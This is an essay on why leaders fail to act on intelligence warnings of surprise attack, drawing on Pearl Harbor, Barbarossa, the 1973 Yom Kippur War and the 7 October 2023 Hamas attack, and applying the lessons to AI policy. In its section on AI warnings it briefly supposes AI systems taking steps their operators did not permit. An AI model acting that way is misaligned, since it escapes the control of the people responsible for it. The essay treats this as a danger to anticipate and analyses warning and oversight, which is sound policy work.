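# Why warnings of surprise attack go unheeded, and what that implies for AI policy

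## What is a warning, and what does acting on one require?

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Five days earlier, Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, had told Joseph Stalin that a source in the German Air Ministry had given that date for the attack. Fitin recalled in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), a translation of his 1970 memoir, that Stalin answered "Disinformation!" and sent him away.

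Historians and political scientists who study surprise attacks have collected many episodes like this one, and they often conclude that the victims had warnings and did not act on them. If they are right, the finding matters outside war too, because a government that plans to deal with a danger once it appears is relying on somebody to notice and report it, and on a leader to believe the report and respond sensibly. A plan for dealing with dangerous AI can depend on the same steps.

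### The basic terms

A warning is a message to someone with authority to act that a specific danger may be coming, though intelligence officers have never settled on a definition. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) reviewed decades of American writing on warning and found that the main terms conflict. An older directive for the US intelligence agencies defined warning as all the measures they take to keep the president from being surprised. The Defense Department now uses the word to mean a distinct communication to a decision-maker.

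A deeper disagreement is whether a warning must persuade someone to act to be successful. Most of the writers in Proctor's survey say it must, and Henry Kissinger supposedly told intelligence officers, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." The handbook of the Pentagon's warning network has a looser standard, under which a good warning makes a decision possible, including a decision to do nothing. Explaining why leaders ignore warnings requires distinguishing the message from its effect. Receptivity is a decision-maker's readiness to believe a warning and act on it.

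Warnings also differ in how much time they leave. Strategic warning is notice, weeks to years ahead, that a danger is building, but not of when or where it will strike. Tactical warning is notice, minutes to days ahead, that a specific attack or event is imminent. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was preceded by both. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) reports that American and British intelligence services warned their governments of an attack about three months ahead, and that Russian field hospitals went up near the border in the last days. The tactical warning at Pearl Harbor was much shorter. Radar detected the Japanese aircraft about an hour before the first bombs fell, but the duty officer took them for American bombers on their way in.

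Proctor would drop the terms "strategic warning" and "tactical warning" altogether, because offices define them differently, some by the rank of the person receiving the warning, for example, and others by the breadth of the threat. But the distinction does capture a real trade-off between how clear a warning is and how much time is left to act on it. The Pentagon's warning network depicts this as a shrinking space for decisions: as a threat becomes more likely and easier to make out, leaders have less time and fewer options. It is also unclear what would count as a clear warning. Copple describes a planning session at which American officers argued for more than ninety minutes over how to define "unambiguous warning" and ended further apart than they began.

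Before anyone can warn, someone has to gather information about the rival or the danger from open or secret sources, which intelligence services call collection. The information contains both signals, which are evidence of the real danger, and noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence. Signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. In *What Stalin Knew*, a review of David Murphy's book of the same name, Steury (2006) cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings of the German invasion that reached Stalin in 1940 and 1941. He also thinks Murphy accepts too many reports as signals. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, may have had nothing to do with an attack on the Soviet Union. Steury still holds Stalin alone responsible for ignoring the warnings he had, but the evidence was less one-sided than the count of 87 suggests.

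A warning system can fail to warn of a danger that comes (a miss) or warn of one that doesn't (a false alarm). Stalin's case was neither, since he was warned of a danger that came. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each year has a 5% chance of a serious danger, that intelligence services detect 80% of the dangers that come, and that a year without danger has a 20% chance of a false alarm. An average century would then have five dangers, of which the services would detect four, and ninety-five years without danger, with nineteen false alarms. Leaders would hear twenty-three warnings, of which four would be right.

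So a leader who dismisses a warning may be acting reasonably, even when the intelligence service is fairly good. The service must also choose when to warn. R. V. Jones, a British pioneer of scientific intelligence in the Second World War, said that it must "bark at the right time". Warning early, on weak evidence, produces false alarms, but a warning that waits for better evidence may come too late to use. Writers on intelligence disagree about which error does more harm. Proctor cites one who thinks that leaders forgive a false alarm much more easily than a miss, and others who think that repeated false alarms dull the response to later warnings, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

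### Capabilities and intentions

Analysts usually divide a military threat into a rival's capabilities and its intentions. They can count aircraft and missiles, but intentions exist in the heads of a few people. In 1992, a task force for the Director of Central Intelligence noted that a foreign leader's intentions are often still fluid early in a crisis, and that no intelligence service can easily predict a decision nobody has made. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the standard American handbook on warning during the Cold War, thought that warning had failed more often because of poor political perception than because of poor military evidence.

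Michael Handel, one of the founders of intelligence studies, advised that it is always safer to plan against what an enemy can do than against what it intends. But Grabo observed that nearly all Western nations have at some time grossly misjudged capabilities too.

The two judgments also overlap. Before the 1973 war, Copple writes, Israeli intelligence reasoned that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles. It thus inferred Egypt's intentions from its weapons. Fifty years later, the Israeli officers who saw evidence of Hamas's attack plan mostly accepted that the plan existed, but James Wirtz reports in Military Strategy Magazine that they dismissed it because they thought Hamas could not carry it out. In his view, they judged the military balance correctly but misjudged how much a weak force could do if it met no alert defenders.

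### Four steps from event to response

Between a rival's first move and a useful response, several people have to get something right. Copple takes an account of the sequence from Thomas Mahnken, a scholar of strategy, who divides it into four steps:

1. The rival acts, and intelligence services either observe the action or fail to.
2. Analysts interpret what the services have collected, correctly or incorrectly.
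3. Decision-makers receive the interpretation and choose whether to act.
4. Those who act take the right action or the wrong one.

A surprise can start at any of these points. Observation partly failed before Pearl Harbor. The Japanese fleet kept radio silence on its way to Hawaii while stations on land sent false traffic, and an American naval intelligence officer assumed that the carriers were still in home waters. Observation can also fail because intelligence services are looking in the wrong place. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence closely watched Egyptian airfields because Egyptian doctrine called for a war to open with air strikes, but Egypt had quietly planned a different opening. For this reason John Gentry, another writer on warning, adds a first step to the sequence, in which intelligence managers and policymakers decide what to look for.

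In the same war, Israeli analysts misinterpreted what they saw. Egypt had held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s, so when Egyptian troops massed there in October 1973, the analysts took the buildup for another exercise.

A warning fails at the decision step when the analysts have done their job but the leader does not act. Fitin's meeting with Stalin is an especially clear example. Allied governments can also disagree at this step. Copple notes that in 2022 Germany and France refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious about invading Ukraine, though the United States and Britain had concluded that he was.

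Action is the easiest step to overlook, because a leader who acts late can still look like one who heeded the warning. In 1973 Israel called up part of its reserves on the morning of 6 October, the day the war began, although its plans had called for starting at least two days earlier. Fitin recalls that Stalin ordered the formations on the border to combat readiness on 21 June 1941, after similar reports from other Soviet services. The Germans crossed the border at dawn the next day.

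Deciding which step failed takes judgment, and scholars can attribute the same surprise to failures at different steps. One example is the Tet Offensive of 1968, a wave of Communist attacks across South Vietnam. According to research by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett that Copple cites, American intelligence gave clear warning of Tet, but the country's leaders, committed to other policies, failed to take it in. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, describe analysts who detected the build-up but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday. The failure was in the decision in the first account and in the interpretation in the second, so the remedies would be quite different.

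Suppose that in the invented century above, leaders act on 30% of the alarms they hear, true or false. The services miss one of the five dangers and warn of the other four, and leaders act on about one of those warnings. That leaves nearly four surprises in the century, roughly three of them despite a correct warning. With other figures, most surprises would come from dangers the services missed. Scholars of surprise attack still disagree about which pattern is closer to the historical record.

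### How the field grew

The study of warning began with Pearl Harbor. According to Barnea's *Strategic Surprise* (2025), early researchers attributed surprise attacks to a lack of information. In 1962, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* made the difficulty of telling signals from noise a central part of the explanation. The shock of the 1973 war then drew a new generation to the subject, including Handel and Richard Betts. Studies of the German invasion of 1941, the Chinese intervention in Korea and the 1973 war found that people had reliable intelligence but misread it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, attention shifted to the failure to "connect the dots" when agencies held separate fragments of evidence and did not share them. More recently, Erik Dahl and others have compared cases systematically, testing receptivity as one of the possible causes. The Hamas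 attack of 7 October 2023 has prompted further work, including that of Wirtz, Copple and Barnea.

Readers should be a little wary of this literature because it consists mostly of studies of failure. A warning that leaders heed in time may leave no disaster to investigate, and Proctor counts the shortage of detailed work on success as one of the literature's major gaps.

### What a warning about AI could be about

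An AI warning could concern at least three dangers. One is an unexpected advance by a rival state or company. Another is a dangerous capability in a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at the time. For example, a developer might find in testing that the model can help an amateur break into computer networks. The third is AI systems taking steps that the people running them did not permit. The old vocabulary fits the first danger better than the other two, because there is a rival to watch. Langan Riekhof and Lin stress that technological surprises, unlike military ones, can happen without anyone intending them.

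In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to overturn the assumption that China could not build competitive AI at scale. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that the release shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow Chinese progress in published papers and patents. They blame too little contact between officials and researchers. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* reports that many leading American AI developers were also surprised, and suggests that the intelligence agencies never turned their early research on the company into a warning. If that is right, DeepSeek was a miss rather than an unheeded warning, because nobody had put the public evidence into a message for someone with authority to act.

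Doubts about warnings have already led to a policy dispute among scholars of war. The Israeli scholar Azar Gat argued in 2024 that every attempt by a state at strategic surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. According to Barnea, Gat concludes that relying on warning is unrealistic and that Israel should keep a much larger standing army instead. Barnea objects to the cost and would rather reform the intelligence services. He points out that warnings sometimes work, as when Mossad predicted the fall of the Shah of Iran a year ahead and the Israeli government stockpiled oil.

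The same choice arises for AI. If leaders ignore good warnings, AI policy could instead rely on advance commitments, which are responses that leaders settle before any warning arrives. Leaders can keep such a response in place permanently or tie it to a trigger, an observable condition that sets it off. The choice depends largely on which of Mahnken's steps tends to fail. Better intelligence is the obvious remedy for failures of observation or interpretation, but leaders may ignore it if the failure lies in the decision.

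## What had leaders been told before Pearl Harbor, Barbarossa and the attacks on Israel?

Scholars of surprise attack most often discuss four cases: Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the German invasion of the Soviet Union six months earlier (codenamed Barbarossa), the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973, and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Each time, someone on the victim's side had evidence of the coming attack. But the evidence was much better in some cases than in others, and it did not always reach the people who could have acted on it.

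### Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941

American officers had been imagining a carrier raid on Pearl Harbor for years. An air attack on the base had been a standard scenario in the fleet's annual exercises since 1928 (Correll, *Pearl Harbor*, 2016). According to Copple, the team playing Japan in war games at the Naval War College opened with the same move. On 30 December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval forces based in Hawaii, wrote to his superiors that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor. The following March the Army and Navy air commanders there, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, jointly concluded that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu was an air raid launched from carriers.

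In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, also reported a rumour, heard through the Peruvian minister, that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble broke out with the United States. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* (2025) attributes the lack of any response partly to a shortage of American intelligence sources in Japan who could have checked the story. Apart from the rumour, these warnings concerned what Japan could do and contained no evidence that it had decided to do it.

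Most of what Washington learned about Japanese decisions came from codebreaking. In the summer of 1940 American codebreakers solved PURPLE, the cipher that carried Japan's most important diplomatic messages, and they called the resulting intelligence Magic. According to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, a chapter of the Navy's 1945 Hewitt inquiry, the Army and the Navy took turns decoding the traffic. Naval intelligence sent the results each day to the chief of naval operations, the president and the State Department, but nobody sent them to Hawaii.

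The US Navy could not read Japan's naval codes, so it relied on traffic analysis to track Japanese warships. This means working out who is transmitting, and from where, without reading the messages. Washington also had too few codebreakers and linguists to handle everything, so it gave diplomatic messages priority over military ones, according to a Pentagon review, *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995).

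Dorn's title names two commanders, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who led the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short, whose soldiers and aircraft were responsible for defending the fleet in harbour. Kimmel and Short learned from Magic only what their superiors chose to put into dispatches.

Their superiors did not tell them, for example, about a message that pointed fairly directly to the harbour. In late September 1941, Tokyo instructed its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. Washington had the decoded text by 9 October. Correll reports that the Navy's chief of war plans refused to let the intelligence leave his office. Kimmel later complained that the message strongly implied an air attack, and Correll thinks the complaint had some merit.

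Four more messages about ships at Honolulu became available in Washington between 3 and 6 December. In one, Tokyo asked for reports twice a week because relations with the United States were so critical. In another, it asked the consulate to report even when no ships had moved. But anyone reading the whole file would have seen similar interest in other ports. In November the Japanese were collecting information on ships and planes at Seattle and Manila, and their naval staff wanted details of Manila's airfields, aircraft and warships.

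Magic was more helpful about timing. On 5 November the Navy translated an instruction to Japan's ambassador in Washington to complete an agreement by the 25th. On 22 November the Army translated a message in which Tokyo extended the deadline to the 29th and added that "after that things are automatically going to happen." By 1 December Washington also had a message in which Tokyo told its ambassador in Berlin that war might come "quicker than anybody dreams."

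#### The warnings sent to Hawaii

Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, used this material in dispatches to Kimmel. On 16 October he wrote that Japan might attack the United States and Britain, and asked for precautions that would not provoke anyone. The next day, in a private letter, he told Kimmel that he did not believe "the Japanese are going to sail into us" and that he had toned the dispatch down. Kimmel sent submarines and patrol planes to Midway and more submarines to Wake, and put some of his ships on twelve hours' notice. Stark approved these measures. On 24 November Stark warned of a possible surprise move "in any direction", including an attack on the Philippines or Guam. A day later he wrote that he still thought Japan would most likely advance into Thailand, Indochina or the Burma Road area.

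Stark sent the strongest message on 27 November. It began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." He expected an aggressive move within days and said that Japanese troop and ship movements pointed to the Philippines, Thailand or the Kra Peninsula, or possibly Borneo. He ordered Kimmel to carry out a "defensive deployment". On the same day General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, warned Short that hostile action was possible at any moment. He ordered Short to carry out reconnaissance and any other measures Short thought necessary, without alarming civilians or revealing American intentions.

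Kimmel and Short discussed the warning and concluded that the attack would come in the western Pacific. Washington thought so too. According to Dorn, the commanders in Hawaii apparently counted on Washington for tactical warning if their own base became a target, while Washington assumed that its earlier strategic warning had put them on guard and did not look closely at what they were doing.

Kimmel mostly carried on as before. His planes and submarines patrolled around Wake and Midway, and his ships hunted for submarines outside the harbour. He kept the fleet in port, with the ships' bows towards the entrance so that they could leave quickly. He had too few planes to search the full circle of ocean around Hawaii. Correll estimates that he could have covered about a third of it, but he and Short searched very little, least of all to the north-west, the most likely direction of approach.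 Japanese intelligence noted on 22 November that American air patrols were very good to the south and south-west of Oahu and generally inadequate to the north.

The warning did not reach far down the chain of command either. Admiral Newton, who left Pearl Harbor in early December with the carrier *Lexington*, two cruisers and five destroyers, testified that nobody had told him of the October dispatch or of either November warning. He gave no special orders to prepare for war.

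Short prepared for sabotage. He had aircraft moved out of their protective shelters and lined up in the middle of the airfields, where sentries could watch them more easily, and his men boxed up and stored the aircraft's ammunition. He assigned some air force technicians to guard duty. His fighters were on four hours' notice, and the ammunition for his anti-aircraft guns was some distance from the guns. According to Dorn, Short thought Marshall had ordered him to undertake reconnaissance by mistake, because the Navy had taken over that task early in 1941, and he assumed that the Navy was doing it. He does not seem to have asked whether it was. His reply to Marshall mentioned sabotage but not reconnaissance, and apparently nobody in the War Department noticed.

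On 2 December Kimmel learned that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, whose radio signals nobody had picked up for more than two weeks. He did not tell Short. Correll sets out who knew what in the last two months:

| Information | Date available | Washington | Kimmel | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's request for ship positions in Pearl Harbor | 9 October | Yes | No | No |
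| War warnings | 27 November | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New call signs for Japanese carriers | 1 December | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of contact with the carriers | 2 December | Yes | Yes | No |
| Destruction of codes at Japanese embassies and consulates | 3–6 December | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan's final diplomatic reply, in fourteen parts | 6–7 December | Yes | No | No |

The entry for Short on the destruction of codes is open to dispute, because Copple writes that the Navy deliberately kept this news from the Army.

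#### The last day

By about nine in the evening on 6 December, codebreakers in Washington had the first thirteen parts of a Japanese reply to the latest American proposals, and a naval officer took copies to the White House and the secretary of the navy. Early the next morning, the codebreakers had the fourteenth part, which broke off the negotiations. They also had a short message instructing the Japanese ambassador to deliver the whole reply at 1 p.m. Washington time, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii.

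The Navy had decoded that instruction before seven in the morning, but it had no Japanese translator on duty that Sunday, so it sent the text to the Army. It reached Stark at about 10:30. Marshall drafted a new alert to the Army's Pacific commands, saying that he did not know what the hour meant but that they should be on guard. The Army's radio could not reach Hawaii, so the alert went by commercial cable, and Short's staff decoded it hours after the attack. It contained little that Short or Kimmel did not already know. The Hewitt inquiry called it speculative whether a faster translation would have got the alert there in time, and equally speculative what either commander would have done with it.

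One of two tactical warnings from Hawaii itself came from a destroyer, which reported an encounter with a submarine about half an hour before the air attack, by one early account. Admiral Bloch, who had predicted an air strike a year before, considered whether this might be the start of something and decided it was not, because there had recently been several mistaken reports of submarines. This appears in a report printed in the hearings of the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack.

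The second was the radar contact at 7:02, when an operator picked up aircraft 136 miles to the north. Short had ordered the Army's mobile radars to operate only from four to seven in the morning, but the operator had stayed on to practise. The duty officer mistook the aircraft for American bombers, and the fighter wing was off duty for the weekend in any case.

The raid began at 7:55 and lasted less than two hours. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) found that more than 300 aircraft from six carriers took part. The attack killed 2,403 Americans.

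No decoded message in this record named Pearl Harbor as a target. Inside Science's *Decrypting the Japanese Cipher Couldn't Prevent Pearl Harbor* (2016) says the Americans knew that an attack was coming, and by the day before even knew when, but could not work out where. This slightly overstates what they knew about the timing, since the decoded instruction gave an hour for delivering a diplomatic note and did not mention an attack.

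Some writers have claimed that Washington knew more. In 1982 John Toland argued that a naval technician in San Francisco had located the Japanese carriers by their radio signals and that President Roosevelt must have heard of it. The technician later called the link to the carriers pure guesswork, and the Japanese fleet had kept complete radio silence. Tokyo had arranged to announce a crisis with the United States through a coded weather forecast, "east wind rain". A naval intelligence officer claimed that the Navy intercepted it on 4 December, but he could not substantiate this before Congress. The only documented broadcast of this kind came hours after the attack and referred to Britain.

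The failure also looks smaller if we consider the whole Pacific. Stobie (2007), in *More to the Story*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college, compared the war warning with what Japan did next. Japanese forces attacked the Philippines, Thailand and Malaya on the first day of the war and Borneo within about a week, so every place on Stark's list was attacked, but the list did not include Hawaii. Dorn still concluded that Kimmel and Short knew enough to have been more vigilant. Both knew that war was imminent and that Japan favoured surprise attacks, and Kimmel knew that the carriers had disappeared. Dorn thought more vigilance might not have prevented the attack but could have reduced the losses.

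### Barbarossa, 22 June 1941

Kimmel never saw the most suggestive evidence, but Stalin saw a great deal of the evidence that Germany would invade, either in the original or in summaries. Writers usually credit Barton Whaley's 1973 study, *Codeword Barbarossa*, with counting eighty-four warnings, while Steury cites eighty-seven. The warnings began in late 1940 and continued until the night before the invasion.

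Hitler signed the order for the invasion of the Soviet Union on 18 December 1940. Before the end of the year, a Soviet military intelligence source in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for a war that would begin in March 1941. That March, Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent the leadership a summary that described several possible German plans of attack, one of them close to the real plan. But he concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after it had beaten Britain or made peace with it. He considered talk of war that spring to be disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence.

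Britain sent a warning. British codebreakers had learned that Germany began moving armoured divisions from the Balkans to southern Poland as soon as Yugoslavia joined the Axis, then stopped the move when a coup in Belgrade upset the arrangement. Winston Churchill saw what this implied and wrote a short message to Stalin on 3 April, attributing the facts to a trusted agent to protect the codebreakers. The British ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, thought the message badly timed and held it back, so it reached the Soviet government only on 19 April. The message described the troop movements but left Stalin to work out what they meant. Churchill also stood to gain more than any other leader from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union.

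Richard Sorge, a German journalist in Tokyo who spied for Soviet military intelligence, was better informed because the German ambassador confided in him. At the end of May Sorge reported that the ambassador expected an attack in the second half of June, and on 1 June he passed on an estimate of about the 15th. The story that he supplied the exact date of 22 June seems to be a later invention. Like several other dates Stalin had been given that spring, the 15th passed without an attack.

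German deception gave Soviet officials other ways to read the build-up. German officers said their divisions in Poland were resting out of reach of British bombers and training to invade England. German intelligence also had a channel into the Soviet embassy in Berlin through Orests Berlings, a Latvian journalist whom the Soviet intelligence station there took for its own agent. Rumours, some of them planted, said that Hitler would first present demands, perhaps for Ukrainian grain or for territory. If so, the army massed on the border was there to apply pressure, and an ultimatum would come before any shooting. On 14 June the Soviet news agency TASS published a statement denying the rumours of war and declaring that Germany was keeping to its 1939 non-aggression pact with Moscow, but Berlin did not reply.

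The best-documented dismissal came three days later and concerned the same source that Fitin discussed with Stalin. On 17 June the state security chief, Vsevolod Merkulov, forwarded a report from the officer in the German Air Ministry, who said that preparations were complete and the attack could come at any time. Stalin wrote across it that Merkulov could send his "source" back to his whore of a mother, since the man was a "disinformer". Fitin recalled in his memoir that the source gave 22 June as the date, but the written report gives no date for the attack. Fitin was writing almost thirty years later and may have supplied the date from hindsight. Even without a date, the report was about as clear as a human source's report is likely to be.

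Soviet commanders could see much of this for themselves. German aircraft photographed the border districts for months, and Stalin restricted attempts to shoot them down because he did not want to provoke Germany. Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, recalled in his memoirs that he and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, asked Stalin in mid-June to put the border troops on alert, and that Stalin refused.

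Stalin finally agreed to alert the border districts on the evening of 21 June, after a German soldier crossed the lines and said that the attack would begin before dawn. Timoshenko and Zhukov sent the order at about half past midnight. They told the districts that a surprise attack was possible on 22 or 23 June, and ordered them to man their firing positions secretly and to disperse and camouflage their aircraft before daybreak. But they also forbade the troops to respond to any provocation, or to take any other measures without special permission. The Germans attacked at about a quarter past three, before many units had received the order.

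### The Yom Kippur War, 6 October 1973

Israel in 1973 depended on warning more than most countries do, because most of its soldiers were reservists with civilian jobs. Its plans assumed 48 hours' notice of an Egyptian attack. Ehud Barak, a later head of Israeli military intelligence, wrote in 1985 that normal life in Israel would be inconceivable without early warning. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025), a study published by the Israeli military's Dado Center, quotes him to show how much of the country's security doctrine depended on such warning.

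Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft and Scud missiles, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This belief, known as the "conception", began as a reasonable inference from good evidence. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser, was working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and had supplied documents in which Egypt asked the Soviet Union for these weapons. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to go to war with the weapons he already had. Copple dates the first visible signs to the same period, when Egypt began to acquire more fighters, anti-aircraft missiles and anti-tank missiles. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, believed that the Egyptian air force would not be ready before the winter of 1973.

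On 25 September 1973, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army had moved into positions for an attack. When Meir asked whether Syria would go to war without Egypt, he said he thought the two would cooperate. Military intelligence did not accept that war was coming, though the government sent some additional tanks to the Golan Heights over the following days.

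Egypt meanwhile announced that it was mobilising reservists for its yearly exercise near the Suez Canal. The announcement did not stand out, because there had been earlier exercises and an alarm that spring had ended without a war. On 4 October, Egypt let it be known that it was sending 20,000 of the reservists home. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer at Israel's Southern Command, had written two papers that week arguing that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not send them on.

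On the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Israeli intelligence learned of the flights within hours and had no good explanation for them. Aerial photographs taken that day showed more Egyptian guns and equipment along the canal than Israel had ever seen there. On 5 October the chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, put the regular army on its highest alert and cancelled leave. Zeira told the ministers and generals that he still thought the probability of war was low, and they did not call up the reserves.

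Israeli military intelligence had also planted listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means of collection", that tapped military communications. They were kept for emergencies because each use risked exposing them. In the week before the war, several officers urged Zeira to switch them on. According to Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli historian of the war, Zeira declined, apart from a brief test, and let Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, believe that the devices were working and had found nothing. Zeira has disputed this.

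The clearest warning came last, from Marwan, who asked for an urgent meeting with Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad. Zamir flew to London and saw him late on 5 October. Marwan told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day, towards sunset. Zamir's message reached Israel before four in the morning on 6 October, about ten hours before the war began. The leadership now believed the warning, and spent part of the morning arguing over what to do. Elazar wanted to mobilise the whole reserve and strike Syria from the air first, while Dayan wanted a much smaller call-up and no first strike. Meir approved a large mobilisation at about nine but refused the air strike because she feared losing American support. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, about four hours earlier than Marwan had said.

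A commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, published its first findings in April 1974. It found that military intelligence had received ample warning information in the days before the war and had misjudged it. The commission blamed the persistent belief in the conception, the ease with which officers explained Egyptian movements as an exercise, and Zeira's assurance to the army that he could give it enough notice to mobilise. It recommended removing Zeira, three other intelligence officers and Elazar, and called for more room for dissent in intelligence analysis. It did not hold Meir or Dayan personally responsible. Many Israelis thought this unfair, and Meir resigned within days. Shapira notes that Zeira later argued that policymakers share the responsibility for judging an enemy's intentions.

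### The Hamas attack, 7 October 2023

Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's plan well before the attack and called it "Jericho Wall". The plan was for a rocket barrage, air and ground attacks on the border defences, and an advance on nearby towns and military bases. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, has acknowledged that versions of the plan reached Israeli intelligence in 2018 and 2022. Copple reports that officers in Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence, dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". It is unclear whether anyone showed the plan to civilian leaders.

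Wirtz collects later warning signs in Military Strategy Magazine, mostly from press reports. In July 2023 an Israeli intelligence analyst reported that Hamas's training exercises matched at least part of the plan, and her warning reached the intelligence officers of the units along the Gaza border. The soldiers who monitored the border cameras repeatedly reported that Hamas men were studying the fence and rehearsing how to break through it. Senior officers received some of these reports but considered the activity routine for militants. Egypt reportedly also warned Israel in the last days before the attack, though no details have emerged.

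Hamas's leaders discussed their attack on Israel only through couriers and secure landlines. On channels they knew Israel was intercepting, they talked about having decided against another round of fighting. Israeli analysts found this easy to accept because they already believed that Hamas was more interested in Gaza's economy than in war. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence judged that Hamas could breach the border barrier in a few places at most. According to Wirtz, the army apparently had no plan for a large surprise attack from Gaza. On 7 October, a Sabbath and a religious holiday, the units on the border were at half strength.

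Most of what is known about the warning signs on the last night comes from inquiries by the Israeli military and the Shin Bet, which published summaries in February and March 2025. During the evening of 6 October, dozens of Hamas operatives activated Israeli SIM cards, which would let them communicate inside Israel. They had done this before without attacking. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, was woken because of the activations and a few other irregularities, and senior officers consulted by telephone in the small hours. They thought an exercise or a limited raid was more likely than a major attack, and agreed to collect more information and meet again in the morning. Some worried that visible preparations would reveal to Hamas how Israel was listening. The Shin Bet sent south a small special team suited to stopping a handful of infiltrators. Nobody put the border divisions on full alert,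 and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, heard of the danger only after the attack began at about 6:30 a.m.

Hamas broke through the barrier in roughly thirty places. Wirtz puts the number of attackers at about 4,000, and the military's inquiry later counted more than 5,000. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took over 250 hostages.

The military concluded in its February 2025 summary that it had failed to protect Israeli civilians, and that its intelligence officers had for years wrongly believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war. They had treated Jericho Wall as a distant ambition while Hamas was turning it into an operational plan. The Shin Bet also admitted that it had not treated the document as a real threat. Shapira, who spent more than 25 years in Israeli military intelligence, agrees that the surprise was first of all a failure of intelligence to give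 early warning. But he also faults the senior command, which, like the intelligence officers, long failed to notice that its assumptions about deterring Hamas and defending against it no longer held.

The military conducted these investigations itself, and the next chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, asked a panel of retired officers under Major General Sami Turgeman to check them. The panel reported in November 2025 that several of the inquiries were inadequate. It judged the intelligence failure more harshly than the first summaries had, finding that the military had held unusually good information about Hamas's plan and that competent analysis of it could have produced a warning. Later that month Zamir dismissed several senior officers from reserve service, including the former heads of military intelligence and the Southern Command. None of these inquiries covered political leaders' decisions,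 and by the end of 2025 the government had not appointed an independent state commission like Agranat's to examine them.

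## Why do leaders fail to act on warnings they have received?

Stalin did not believe the report from the German Air Ministry. Golda Meir and her ministers took Ashraf Marwan's warning seriously, but spent part of the last morning before the war arguing over what to do. Scholars have offered several explanations for such delays, and one that fits Stalin's may not fit Meir's. Most of these explanations assume that the warnings were good enough to act on, an assumption Erik Dahl disputes.

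### Signals and noise

In her account of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter puts little blame on individuals. She thought the officials who missed the attack were "honest, dedicated, and intelligent men" (quoted in Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, *Roundtable 10-15*, 2018). In the autumn of 1941 they had no way to tell the few reports that mattered from the many that did not, though the difference is clear in hindsight.

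Noise, the irrelevant information surrounding a real signal, mostly explains why nobody writes a warning, or why a warning looks weak when it arrives. Tokyo's request for ship positions in Pearl Harbor, for example, stands out much less beside its inquiries about other ports. Noise explains less about Stalin's failure to act in the last week before the German invasion, because Merkulov and Fitin had already identified the signal and reported it to him.

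In a 1965 article comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, Wohlstetter wrote that the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point in his foreword to her book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). His list of the elements of surprise includes dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of", which describes General Short's belief that the Navy was searching the seas around Hawaii. It also includes people who cannot act until they are sure the crisis has come, when it is usually too late. The Israeli officers who agreed in the small hours of 7 October 2023 to gather more information and meet again in the morning seem to fit that description.

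### Expectations that absorb the evidence

Robert Jervis gave the standard psychological account in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People interpret new information in the light of what they already believe, so a report that would alarm an outsider can seem to them to confirm their beliefs. Jervis did not regard this as simple stupidity, because nobody can make sense of ambiguous reports without some prior theory, and an analyst who gave up a well-supported belief at the first contrary report would often be wrong. The danger is that contrary reports arrive one at a time, and the analyst explains each away without weighing them together. Ephraim Kam, an Israeli scholar of surprise attack, defined surprise as the result of an action or development that runs contrary to expectations (quoted in Barnea).

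Israel's "conception" of 1973 fits this account closely. Even the flight of the Soviet families, which nobody could explain, did not change Zeira's estimate.

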